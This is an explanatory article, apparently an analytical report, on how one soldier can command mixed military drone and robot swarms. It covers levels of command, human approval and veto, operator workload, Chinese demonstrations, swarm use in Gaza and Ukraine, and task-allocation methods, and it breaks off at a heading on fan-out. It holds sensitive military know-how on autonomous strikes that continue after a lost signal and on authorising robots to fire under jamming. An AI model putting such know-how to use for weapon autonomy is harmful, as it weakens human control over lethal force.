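# Single-operator control of mixed military drone swarms: interfaces and the limits of supervision

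## What it means for one person to control a swarm

A military drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and that one person, the operator, can command as a group. The vehicles may fly, drive or walk. Part of the attraction is saving manpower. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites an estimate that it can take up to 168 people to keep one Predator, a large US military drone, in the air for 24 hours. A swarm is supposed to reverse that ratio, so that one person controls many vehicles. Armies are now building versions for infantry, in which a soldier directs ground robots and small drones by voice, with an instrumented glove or with a stick on the rifle. How well one person can control a swarm depends on how much of the work software does after an order is given, and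 on how much attention the operator has left for the rest.

### Swarms and mixed swarms

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define a swarm as a system whose robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Five drones flown by five pilots, or by one pilot who switches between them, do not meet this definition because none adjusts to the others. Experts disagree about the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least 40. Size is a poor guide to whether a group is a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each one, and the drones made no decisions of their own. A drone that drops out of such a show can leave a hole in the picture, whereas in a swarm another robot can take over its work. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Adams,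 Hamell and Walker, describes a swarm that could automatically replace a drone whose battery was running low.

In a uniform swarm, any robot can do any job. A mixed (or heterogeneous) swarm combines different types, such as legged ground robots and aerial drones, or similar robots with different payloads. A person or program then has to match robots to jobs. To survey the outside of a building, for example, the software that Adams and colleagues used had to find drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Mixed swarms are harder to build, and the operator also has to keep track of what each robot can do.

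### Four levels of command

Suppose a soldier has three ground robots and two drones to find out whether anyone is inside a two-storey house across the street. The soldier's order to them can take four forms.

| Level of command | What the soldier does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Drives one robot through the front door by hand, watching its camera, while the other four wait | Keeps the robot stable and turns stick movements into motion |
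| Waypoints | Marks points on a map for each of the five robots | Finds a path between the points and avoids obstacles |
| Tactic | Selects the house and orders "search this building" | Chooses the robots, divides the house among them and plans their routes |
| Goal | Asks for the house to be made safe to enter | Also chooses the tactics, their order and the moment to stop |

Teleoperation, or steering from a distance, gives the soldier the finest control and takes the most effort. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone et al., 2018), a survey of the field, cites an experiment with up to four drones in which manual control was the most demanding mode and became sharply more demanding as the number of drones rose. With waypoints, the soldier no longer has to steer but still has to write a separate set of orders for every robot.

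The big change comes with the tactic, or play, which directs the whole group with one order, so adding five robots need not mean giving five more orders. Adams, a roboticist, told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, as a quarterback would in American football. In two simple collecting tasks that Hussein and colleagues review, neither the number of instructions nor the operator's workload changed much with the size of the swarm. But the soldier can only order plays that somebody has programmed. If the library has "search" and "surround" but nothing for a house that is on fire, the soldier has to return to setting waypoints or steering.

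Giving the swarm a goal is the most ambitious level of control. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". Since then, language models have become able to turn a spoken sentence into a structured plan. The harder problem is that a short order still leaves out most of what the person meant. For example, "safe to enter" leaves open whether a locked cupboard must be checked and how long to spend on it.

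Real systems mix the levels. The commander in Adams and colleagues' system could choose particular vehicles for a tactic or let the software choose. Naming the vehicles gave the commander more control but took longer. An operator at any level can also limit where and when the swarm operates. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.

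### One order from start to finish

When a soldier points at a house and orders a search, software first has to work out which building the soldier means and which tactic to select from the library. A misheard word can lead it to choose the wrong building or tactic before any robot has moved.

The next step is to divide the work among the vehicles. In Adams and colleagues' system, a central program called the dispatcher did this by turning each tactic into instructions for individual vehicles, and it could pick suitable ones close to the target. For the house, it might send two ground robots through the front door and post the third at the back, with one drone at the upper windows and the other above the roof. Each vehicle then plans its own route, and either the dispatcher or the vehicles themselves keep them out of each other's way.

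As the robots work, they send the soldier updates, which may include their positions, battery levels, a marker where a camera has found something, or a spoken warning that a tactic has failed. This picture is never quite complete. Adams and colleagues' vehicles needed a clear line to a base station to stay in contact, and they sometimes lost it. A robot in a cellar could easily lose contact too.

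Now a drone at an upper window detects a person holding something long. If the swarm is only there to observe, the soldier gives a new order and the loop starts again. If one of the robots carries a weapon, the rules may also require human confirmation, meaning that a person must approve before the weapon fires. This is likely to be the slowest step. Hussein and colleagues note that a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a human's, so five robots can produce questions much faster than one soldier can answer them.

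### Approval, veto and no part at all

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually distinguish three human roles. With a person *in the loop*, the system proposes a strike but does not carry it out until the soldier approves. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while the soldier watches and can stop it. With a person *out of the loop*, the soldier launches the swarm and has no further part in choosing or approving targets.

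Approval and veto rules differ in practice when the soldier does not respond, for example because the radio is jammed or the soldier is under fire. The weapon does not fire under an approval rule, but under a veto rule it does, unless the designers have made it stop when contact is lost.

None of this follows from the level of command. A soldier can state a broad goal and still approve every shot, or steer a robot by hand to the door and then let it pick targets alone. Most swarms in any case leave people out of the loop for small matters such as avoiding a wall, so the label only means something once it is clear which decision it refers to. (Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. It is quite possible to be in the loop in the legal sense and out of it in this one.)

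A supervisor can have more options than approving or rejecting what a swarm proposes. In CODE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), uncrewed vehicles recommended actions, and the supervisor could accept them, reject them or send the group to collect more data. The option to collect more data may matter most, because whether an approval amounts to meaningful human control, the disputed standard for responsibility over an attack, depends largely on what the supervisor knew and had time to check.

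### Workload and situational awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity. In *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a NASA study, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) divide the mental part into noticing things, making sense of them and responding. Too much workload is called overload, as when three robots report at once and the soldier misses the report that mattered. Too little is called underload, as when the robots search for twenty minutes without finding anything, the soldier's mind wanders, and then an alert needs an answer in seconds. Hooey and colleagues point out that people are bad at passive monitoring and that long quiet stretches make them complacent. More automation therefore does not always help. It can even add work, since somebody has to watch the automation and sort out its failures.

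The point at which normal workload becomes overload is hard to define objectively. A higher workload does not necessarily hurt performance. Adams and colleagues stress that the effect depends on whether tasks compete for the same capacity. For example, a person watching a street can also listen to a report, but cannot watch a screen at the same time.

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people how hard a task felt. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration), and a weighted average gives the overall score. It is inexpensive, and so widely used that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method. But the overall score can hide ten seconds of panic in a calm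 half-hour, and because people answer afterwards, a system cannot use their answers to lighten the operator's load during the task. For that, researchers use measures such as heart rate or brain activity, but these can also be unreliable. Heart rate, for example, also rises with physical exertion.

Situational awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the house, the soldier should know that a drone has stopped at an upper window, that it stopped because it found a person, and that a ground robot on the stairs is about to meet that person. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) cautions that good awareness does not guarantee a good result. A low workload score also does not prove that awareness is good, because an operator who has missed the person at the window may feel relaxed.

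### Why a soldier on foot is a harder case

Adams and colleagues' system assumed that the commander worked from a dedicated command centre near the battlefield, with a reliable data link. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, held a controller in each hand and stood between two tracking beacons on tripods. Hardly any of this would be practical in a street fight. A soldier on foot has at least one hand on a weapon, which is the main argument for speech, gestures and a control stick mounted on the rifle.

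An operator's visual attention is more limited than their ability to work the controls. The operator at a desk only needs to be aware of what is happening around the robots, while the soldier across from the house must also watch the street, where somebody may be aiming at the soldier. A headset that improves the view of the robots can block the view of the street. Headsets have a drawback even at a desk. Hussein and colleagues cite a comparison in which virtual-reality glasses gave operators better awareness than an ordinary screen but also a higher workload. They also report that people can need up to seven seconds to return to a task after an interruption, a delay that is more dangerous for the soldier on the street than for someone in an office.

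Noise can drown out both spoken orders and spoken alerts, and operators also face fatigue and fear. Hooey and colleagues adopt the older idea that workload arises from the task, the circumstances and the person's skill together. If that is right, giving the same order to the same five robots is a different job in the street than at a desk, and a score measured at a desk can't be assumed to apply there.

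### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about single operators comes from very different kinds of sources. A public demonstration shows that a system worked at least once, under conditions its makers chose. Combat reports describe use under real danger, but they usually come from a party to the war or a manufacturer, and they seldom record what the operator saw or how long a decision took. Mathematical models estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, but the estimates are only as good as the times and error rates used to calculate them. Experiments on voice, glove and stick controls tend to measure whether the machine recognized the command, which is a narrower question than whether the person stayed in control.

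Simulator studies can compare conditions properly but are less realistic. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed seven-second clips of moving drones to 34 people recruited online and asked them which colour of drone had vanished. Participants tended to rate the task as harder when the swarm had just shrunk slightly than when its size had stayed the same, but their accuracy barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference. However, participants gave no orders, whereas Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend most of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems while software does most of the monitoring.

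Field exercises test real robots in real weather, which matters because, as UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020) warns, success in a laboratory or in controlled airspace is only a beginning. But the exercises are expensive, and very few people get to command in them. Adams and colleagues' results come from two commanders who had both helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week. A newly trained infantryman might do much worse with it.

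## What armies have demonstrated and what has been used in combat

The best-known attempt to put a mixed swarm under one soldier is Chinese. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed four-legged "robot wolves" that a soldier can direct by voice, with a glove or with a control stick on the rifle. The same week it showed a drone system said to need one operator for 96 aircraft, and in December a humanoid robot working with three of the wolves. Reports of swarms in combat, from Gaza and Ukraine, are less detailed. Those that include numbers describe much smaller groups run by more people.

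### The robot wolves

China North Industries Group, the country's biggest maker of land weapons, began research on four-legged combat robots in 2020 and first showed them in public in late 2022. It now sells three models. Anying does reconnaissance, Jidi carries supplies and Yuxue attacks, according to Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), which carries a China Daily interview with the project manager, Zeng Kan. English-language reports usually call the models Shadow, Polar and Bloody. Because the models have different roles, a pack of them is a mixed swarm even without drones.

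Zeng said the robots can carry 25 kilograms, climb steps 30 centimetres high and work at an altitude of 5,000 metres. Their top speed is 15 kilometres per hour, about as fast as a person running hard. A battery lasts at least two hours and is quick to replace, but the idea of one soldier leading a pack leaves out the person who replaces it. The armed model can carry an automatic rifle, a grenade launcher or very small missiles, with a range of hundreds of metres.

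Once the robots have a mission, they map their surroundings, plan their own routes, avoid obstacles and share what they find. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* likens this shared information to a "shared brain", which would let a soldier direct the pack without steering each robot. But the reports do not list the commands the robots accept, so the soldier may be ordering tactics or setting waypoints for each robot.

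Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*, which retells a report in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, lists three control methods: voice commands, a "tactical glove" and a control stick that fits on a rifle. Statement's *Not Just Drones* quotes the newspaper's original sentence, which begins with a fourth, "terminal consoles". A console has a screen and needs a person who can look at it. A soldier with a glove might give simple orders while somebody at a console checks what the robots have found. The reports do not specify which method the operators used for which task, or how often an order failed.

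Zeng also said that a robot that has locked on to a target sends information to its human controllers and waits for permission to fire. Tom's Hardware reports the same rule. This is the manufacturer's claim, made while it was promoting the robots to foreign buyers. Neither account describes what the soldier sees before giving permission, which is a problem when the soldier's only controls are a glove and a microphone.

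The evidence that the robots can work with drones is weaker than the evidence for the robots themselves. In March, CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026), from the international arm of Chinese state television, listed coordination with drones among the wolves' abilities. In December, CCTV presented much the same ability as an upgrade. Neither report gives the number of drones or explains whether one person commanded both the robots and the drones.

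Chinese troops have at least trained with the robots. *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) describes the robots' first public appearance in an army exercise, with two motorized infantry companies of the 76th Group Army in July 2025. Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes an assault exercise with several armed wolves in October 2025. An August 2026 video from China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* showed soldiers training with robot dogs and small drones, but its caption didn't include how many machines were used or the crew size.

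Analysts interpret this record differently. The Shiv Nadar study calls the robots part of "standing doctrine" on the Himalayan border. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that a networked pack could cover more ground than separate robots, support several units at once and keep working after losing some of its members. But the memo relies on Chinese reporting and training footage for its account of how the wolves work together, so it cannot independently confirm that the network works. Garcia (2025), in the Canadian Army Journal, concludes that the Chinese army has tested uncrewed systems for urban warfare extensively but that the technology is not yet mature. That article came out before the 2026 broadcasts, but nothing in them shows that the technology has matured since. An exercise shows that a unit has the robots and has practised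 with them, but not whether one soldier controlled the whole pack or each robot had its own handler out of shot.

### Atlas and the 200-drone swarm

Atlas, a drone swarm system from the state company China Electronics Technology Group, consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones. The drones can have different payloads, so reconnaissance drones can go first, followed by drones that jam the enemy's electronics and then attack drones. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) states that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, the full load of two launch vehicles.

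The test that CCTV filmed was much narrower than this claim. The organizers put three similar-looking targets on a range, one of them a command vehicle. The system searched the area, picked out the command vehicle and launched drones, which locked on to it in the air and hit it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, told viewers that the swarm had identified the vehicle "autonomously" and that an "autonomous strike" would follow. CCTV filmed an operator at work but did not explain what the operator did or mention anyone approving the target, although reports on the robot wolves stress human permission.

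CCTV does not say how many drones flew in the test, and its 79-second film ends with an animation of a swarm. Each launcher releases one drone every three seconds, so two launchers working side by side could release the full 96 in less than two and a half minutes, an average of one every second and a half. Nobody could instruct or check each drone at that pace. The operator can choose the mission and the mix of drones beforehand and then watch the group as a whole, which may be all that "controlling" means here.

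A little earlier in 2026, Chinese state television made a larger claim, showing one soldier controlling 200 drones, according to a Tom's Hardware article republished by 3DTested. The drones came from an older launcher, Swarm I, which also holds 48, so launching 200 would require five launchers or a pause to reload. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology, told CCTV that every drone carried an "intelligent algorithm", which the drones reportedly used to keep formation and divide reconnaissance and strike tasks among themselves.

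Both figures count only the person at the controls. Even if one operator is enough once the drones are airborne, people still have to drive and load the launchers, prepare the payloads and maintain the aircraft. The published accounts leave out the size of that crew and what the operator would do if, say, ten of the 200 drones went to the wrong place.

### The humanoid and the wolves

In early December 2026, ahead of the Zhuhai air show, CCTV showed an adult-sized humanoid robot in a helmet and body armour. On a test range, it crawled forward and placed a tube-shaped explosive charge of the kind engineers use to clear obstacles. Three robot wolves worked with it, one of them a small new model. According to *中国航展上，人形机器兵首次亮相！* (2026), a Chinese report relaying CCTV, this model carries explosives and can attack by blowing itself up. Prototypes of the humanoid exist for engineering, chemical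 defence and reconnaissance.

The humanoid crouches and gestures to the wolves behind it, which the broadcast explained as a sign that the way ahead was safe. A Chinese commentary, *人形机器兵+机器狼 看完不烧心 未来战场新逻辑*, took the scene as proof of a robot squad with the humanoid as its forward commander. But a Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Повзає та повторює рухи людини* (2026), points out that the scene does not show that the machine judged the situation or decided to move the group. The humanoid carries equipment to link it to other robots by optical fibre, 5G and radio. If it had a data link to the wolves, it would hardly need hand signals, so the gesture may have been for the camera.

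The claim about copying an operator's movements is easier to check. CCTV said that the robot could match the movements of a person wearing a control device "100%". In the demonstration, a journalist wore the device and the robot copied the journalist raising an arm, squatting, standing up and walking forward. These are large, simple movements on a prepared site. CCTV gave no figures for delay or position error, so it is unclear what the 100% measures. The journalist did not use the device to place the charge, which would have been a much harder test. The ability is also not entirely new. In November 2025 Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that the Chinese army had shown visitors from 13 countries a robot that copied a soldier's combat moves in real time.

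Whole-body teleoperation, in which the robot copies the operator's movements, also makes it harder for one person to run a swarm. An operator who must crawl to make the humanoid crawl has little capacity left for three robot wolves. A manufacturer's representative, Wang Xiaosen, said that the humanoid could patrol by itself using optical and radar sensors, but the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that it still needed an operator to get past obstacles. If Song is right, a group of one humanoid and three wolves could need two people on difficult ground, one to move the humanoid and another to watch the wolves. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026) adds in *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* that it is not known whether the humanoid has reached combat units.

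Some footage of Chinese robot soldiers is fake. In *Fact check*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Steinwehr (2026) found that AI had generated a viral 48-second video of a dozen humanoids firing machine guns in front of snowy mountains. The CCTV films are better evidence because they identify the manufacturers and engineers and show machines that have also appeared at arms fairs. But viewers cannot tell how many attempts came before a successful run, and the films barely show the person in charge of the machine.

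### Gaza, 2021

Israel's use of drones in Gaza in May 2021 is often called the first use of a swarm in combat. New Scientist reported that June that the Israeli military had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, described the operation in the Defense One article *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021). The drones helped find hidden positions, and the army combined their information with other intelligence. Mortars and ground-launched missiles then helped strike dozens of targets, some of them miles from the border.

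On this account, the drones largely searched for targets for other weapons. This gave people a chance to make decisions after a drone found something and before a mortar fired, but how much they used that chance is unknown. Israel has not published how many drones flew together, how many people operated them or how the software divided the search. The case therefore supports the claim that an army has used coordinated drones in war, but it cannot show how many drones each operator controlled.

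### Ukraine since 2025

The most detailed public account of swarms in combat concerns Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (Wall Street Journal, September 2025) reported that Ukrainian forces had used Swarmer's software for about a year, first to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers and equipment. An officer whose unit had used it more than a hundred times said the unit usually flew three drones together. Other units had flown as many as eight, and the company had tested 25.

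In a typical mission, one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. An operator gives them an area to search and an order to engage when they find the enemy position. The reconnaissance drone works out a route for the other two, and the drones decide between them which will drop its bomb and when. If one runs low on battery, the others adapt. This coordination makes the group a swarm, though a very small one.

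The mission takes a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, it would take nine people. This is a large reduction, but it still leaves one person for every drone. The crew also divides work that a soldier with a glove would have to do alone, since the planner and the navigator do much of the thinking about where the drones should go.

The newspaper reported that a person still makes the decision to use force, but the officer's description leaves unclear when. If the operator orders the drones to engage before they have found the position, the operator approves an area and a type of target, and the software matches that approval to a particular trench some minutes later. The robot wolves supposedly find the target before requesting approval. Both procedures can be called "human in the loop", but the second gives the operator a specific target to judge.

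Many other Ukrainian operations with large numbers of drones are not swarms. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries. President Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, whereas Atlas uses a similar number of drones with a single operator. The Ukrainian drones did not need to coordinate, because each pilot could steer to a separate parked aircraft.

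Ukraine has also used ground robots and drones together. In July 2025 its Third Assault Brigade said that small attack drones and ground robots carrying explosives had struck a Russian position in the Kharkiv region, and that the surviving soldiers had surrendered to the machines with no Ukrainian infantry present. This is closer to the mixed force in the Chinese films than anything Swarmer has described. But remote operators guided the machines, and the brigade did not call them a swarm or say how many people took part. The attack shows that a mixed group can be useful in combat, but not that one person can control it.

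### Jamming and lost links

A radio-controlled drone receives the operator's commands over one link and sends video and status reports back over another. Most drones also use satellite signals to find their position, and the members of a swarm need to keep track of each other. A jammer drowns out one or more of these signals with noise on the same frequencies.

If a drone's video fails, the operator may still be able to order it home but cannot see what it is about to hit. If only the command link fails, the operator can see a mistake happening but cannot stop it. A loss of satellite navigation is harder to notice because the drone may keep reporting the wrong position, and a drone ordered to search one house can end up searching the house next door. If the drones lose contact with each other, two of them may attack the same target while a third waits for instructions.

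Links also tend to fail during the final approach, when an operator would want a last look at the target. The drone is then far from its operator and close to the enemy's jammers, and as it descends, hills and buildings block the signal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause among several. Each of these drones had its own pilot, so lack of supervision does not explain the failure rate.

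One remedy is an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries commands and video. Radio jamming does not affect it, so the operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can supervise a single drone closely. Both sides in Ukraine fly such drones in large numbers. The method suits swarms badly because every drone trails kilometres of fibre, which can snag or cross when drones change places, and this restricts the free movement that makes a swarm useful.

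The other remedy is to let the drone finish without its operator. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A gain that large gives armies a strong reason to adopt it, whatever they think about human control. Ukraine's security service said that some of the Spider's Web drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of artificial intelligence and detonated when they reached their assigned targets. People had chosen those targets but could not call off the attack after the signal was lost.

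eWeek's *China’s Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* reports that the Chinese Swarm I and Swarm II systems are meant to keep operating when an enemy jams their communications. Zhang Wei, the engineer in the Atlas film, told CCTV that the goal was "coordination without communication", with each drone inferring what the others are about to do when no signals get through. In principle drones can do this if they all start with the same plan and rules and can observe one another. For example, a drone that sees its neighbour turn towards the left-hand target can take the right-hand one. The public reports describe no test of this under jamming.

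If a swarm can coordinate without signals, it will stay together, but it will also send none, so the operator's screen will show old positions or nothing. The operator then has to supervise before launch, by choosing the area, target type, time limit and conditions for giving up. The robot wolves need an operator's approval to fire, so an enemy could stop them from firing by jamming the radio link. An army that finds this unacceptable has to authorize the robots in advance to fire, and the confirmation that the manufacturer advertises would then apply only in good radio conditions.

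### Numbers on display and under fire

| Case | Robots | People | Left to software | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot wolves, 2026 | Three in the December film | One soldier claimed | Mapping, routes, finding targets | Orders and permission to fire |
| Atlas, 2026 | Up to 96 claimed; number in the test not given | One operator; rest of crew not given | Identifying the target, formation, strike | Not described |
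| Swarm I, 2026 | 200 claimed | One soldier; rest of crew not given | Formation and division of tasks | Not described |
| Gaza, 2021 | Not published | Not published | Coordinating the search; details not published | Not published in detail |
| Swarmer in Ukraine, to September 2025 | Usually 3, at most 8 | Three for a typical mission | Route, timing and order of attack | Search area and order to engage |
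| Spider's Web, 2025 | 117 | About one pilot per drone | Finishing the attack if the signal failed | Targets and steering |

Chinese demonstrations have shown 96 or 200 drones per person, while in combat a Ukrainian crew of three usually controls three drones. Part of the difference comes from counting, because the Chinese figures include only the operator. Counted that way, the usual Ukrainian ratio is three drones to one person. Atlas's 96 drones per operator is still more than thirty times that, or twelve times the Ukrainian figure if the eight-drone missions also had a single operator.

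The tasks differ too. Two small bombs may be enough for a trench, and a unit short of drones has no reason to send 96. A small swarm in Ukraine may therefore reflect what the mission needed rather than the most an operator could manage. The figures also come from different times. Swarmer's date from September 2025, and Ukrainian units may well fly larger groups now. But an operator in combat also has to cope with jamming, losses and an enemy who hides, and the Atlas film shows none of these.

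The combat reports are also biased. Swarmer sells the software, and the officer who praised it spoke for a unit that had chosen to keep using it. "More than a hundred" uses is little evidence of reliability without the number that failed. Armies at war also have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine said Spider's Web had hit 41 Russian aircraft, while US officials told Reuters it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Outsiders could compare those claims with satellite pictures of the airfields, but no such record exists of what an operator saw, missed or approved.

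The Swarmer account is still the most useful of these sources for judging single-operator control, because it gives the size of the whole crew and describes which decisions people made and which were automated. It supports the modest claim that coordination software can cut the crew for a small attack from nine people to three.

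## How one order directs many robots, and how many one person can supervise

Coordination software can send one order to a hundred robots almost as easily as to three, but the operator's attention is limited. Robots get stuck, break down and find things that a person has to look at, and this happens more often as the number of robots grows. Researchers use two fairly simple models to quantify the problem. Fan-out estimates how many robots one person can keep working, and queueing theory estimates how long a robot's request waits for an answer.

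### From a tactic to jobs for single robots

OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested large mixed swarms in mock towns, produced detailed accounts of how an order reaches the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes RISE, the system the defence company Northrop Grumman built for the programme. RISE breaks a tactic down into primitives, each a job for one robot, such as moving to a certain point. The primitives use algorithms, the routines that read a robot's sensors and drive its motors.

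The tactic "overhead scan" divides the airspace into regions and sends drones to them with a series of "move-to" primitives. On each drone, the primitive uses one algorithm to work out the drone's position, another to plan a path and another to avoid obstacles. Tactics can also contain other tactics, so a "breach" might combine watching a building, entering it and exploring the inside.

A robot can run several primitives at once. While one moves the robot, another can interrupt the move to engage a threat that the robot cannot escape. Anyone who orders a move therefore also orders whatever the other primitives may do on the way, and needs to know what that includes.

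*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how CCAST, the system that Adams and colleagues studied, carries out a single tactic. To survey a building, the dispatcher picks the five nearest free drones with the right cameras, assigning one to each side and one to the roof. Each drone takes off, climbs to a randomly chosen height and plans its own route above the rooftops. The drones assigned to the walls then descend, often to about five metres above the ground, because what they are looking for may be beside a door or under a window. Afterwards, the drones return to where they started or go on to another building.

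The operator can also prepare much of this in advance. A CCAST mission plan groups tactics into phases, such as gathering information, locating an enemy and attacking, and the operator can start each phase with a signal. The operator can therefore do more of the work before the mission, when there is more time to think. This helps less if the enemy is not where the plan assumed, because the operator then has to write new orders while the swarm is in the air.

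### Dispatchers and bids

CCAST's dispatcher chooses robots based on the positions and conditions they report. RISE uses an auction instead. The central software announces the jobs that make up a tactic. Each robot scores its suitability for each job, using its distance, battery level, health and a few other factors, and sends the scores back as bids. The central software compares the bids and announces which robot gets which job.

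Suppose a soldier outside the two-storey house wants robots to look through an upper window and guard the back door, and three robots are free. In this invented example, each robot's bid is its travel time in seconds, plus 20 if its battery is low, so the lowest bid is best.

| Robot | Upper window | Back door |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 20 | 15 |
| Drone B, low battery | 40 + 20 = 60 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
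| Ground robot | Cannot reach it | 25 |

If the software fills one job at a time and starts with the back door, drone A wins the door with a bid of 15. That leaves only drone B for the window, at 60, for a total of 75. If the software compares complete assignments, it sends drone A to the window and the ground robot to the door, for a total of 45. A sensible rule like "send the nearest suitable robot" can therefore give a poor result just because of the order in which the jobs came up. This example has only four possible assignments, but with 50 jobs and 100 robots there are far too many to list. Designers then need methods that find the best assignment without listing them all, or they settle for one that is good enough.

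The bids also reflect only the factors the designers included. The soldier may want to keep drone A in reserve, or may know that the people in the house will hear a drone at the back door but not a parked ground robot. If the software can't account for this, the soldier has to notice the assignment and change it, which takes some of the time the auction was supposed to save.

An auction can run without a central auctioneer, and researchers have built swarms in which the robots divide the jobs among themselves. Taranta and colleagues preferred to keep the decision central because this makes clear which robots will take a job and when, and reduces the number of messages on a network that hundreds of robots share. But a robot out of radio contact then cannot bid or receive a job.

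In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020), the operator shades areas of interest on a tablet instead of assigning jobs. Every robot receives the whole drawing and plans its movements so that the group spends time in each area in proportion to that area's importance. The robots share where they have been to avoid covering the same ground twice. A robot that loses contact goes on to search the entire area by itself, less efficiently but without waiting for instructions. The team tried this in the field with four wheeled robots.

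The drawback is that the operator knows roughly where the swarm will spend its time but not which robot will be at a given corner in two minutes. This hardly matters for a search, but if some of the robots carry weapons, the operator may need to know exactly where those are.

### Keeping robots apart and in the air

Robots can get in each other's way even when jobs are assigned well. CCAST's robots were less than half a metre across, but their satellite positions could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team spaced them five metres apart in the launch area. In the air, the drones flew at random heights, between 25 and 50 metres at the last exercise, which helped to separate them. The route-planning software also had a random element, so that two drones with the same destination would tend to take different paths.

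A drone that could not find a clear path hovered while it replanned, which used battery power. This limits useful swarm size independently of the operator. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots at first raised the swarm's total output, although each robot achieved less, and then began to lower the total.

The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. Keeping 100 drones in the air with 15-minute flights means launching a replacement every nine seconds on average. The operator did not have to order the replacements, but people on the ground had to change the batteries by hand.

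### How effort grows with the size of the swarm

Adding robots to the swarm can affect the operator's effort in three ways. If one order directs the whole group, the effort stays constant, and an order that takes 10 seconds for five robots also takes 10 seconds for 50. If each robot needs its own 10-second order, the effort grows in proportion, from 50 seconds for five robots to 500 seconds for 50. The effort grows faster than that when the operator has to coordinate the robots with each other. Taranta and colleagues borrow an example in which two vehicles push a box from its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to move the box in a straight line. In the worst case, every pair of robots could need such attention, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five robots to 1,225 with 50.

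An operator's effort can stay the same as the number of robots grows if the order does not mention individual robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) extended the tablet drawings to simulated swarms of up to 50 robots. The operator marks areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green, and the same drawing works for any number of robots. If some drop out, the others continue to follow the drawing and the operator does not have to redraw it.

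This only describes the effort of giving the order, and one mission can involve all three kinds of growth. "Search this building" is one order for any number of robots. If each robot sends back pictures that somebody has to check, the checking grows in proportion to the number of robots. If two robots block each other on the stairs and the software cannot separate them, the operator has to decide which should back up, and the number of such conflicts can grow faster than the number of robots.

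The OFFSET operators who directed more than 100 robots gave most of their orders to groups. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, an engineer said the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective". The operators also had help with the work that grows with the number of robots. The Northrop Grumman team divided its people into five roles. A commander made the plan, and an operator turned it into tactics. A "health engineer" watched for faulty robots and tried to fix them remotely, while a field officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired the robots. The team found that each role was about as much as one person could handle. A soldier leading a pack alone would have to combine at least two of these roles.

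### Fan-out

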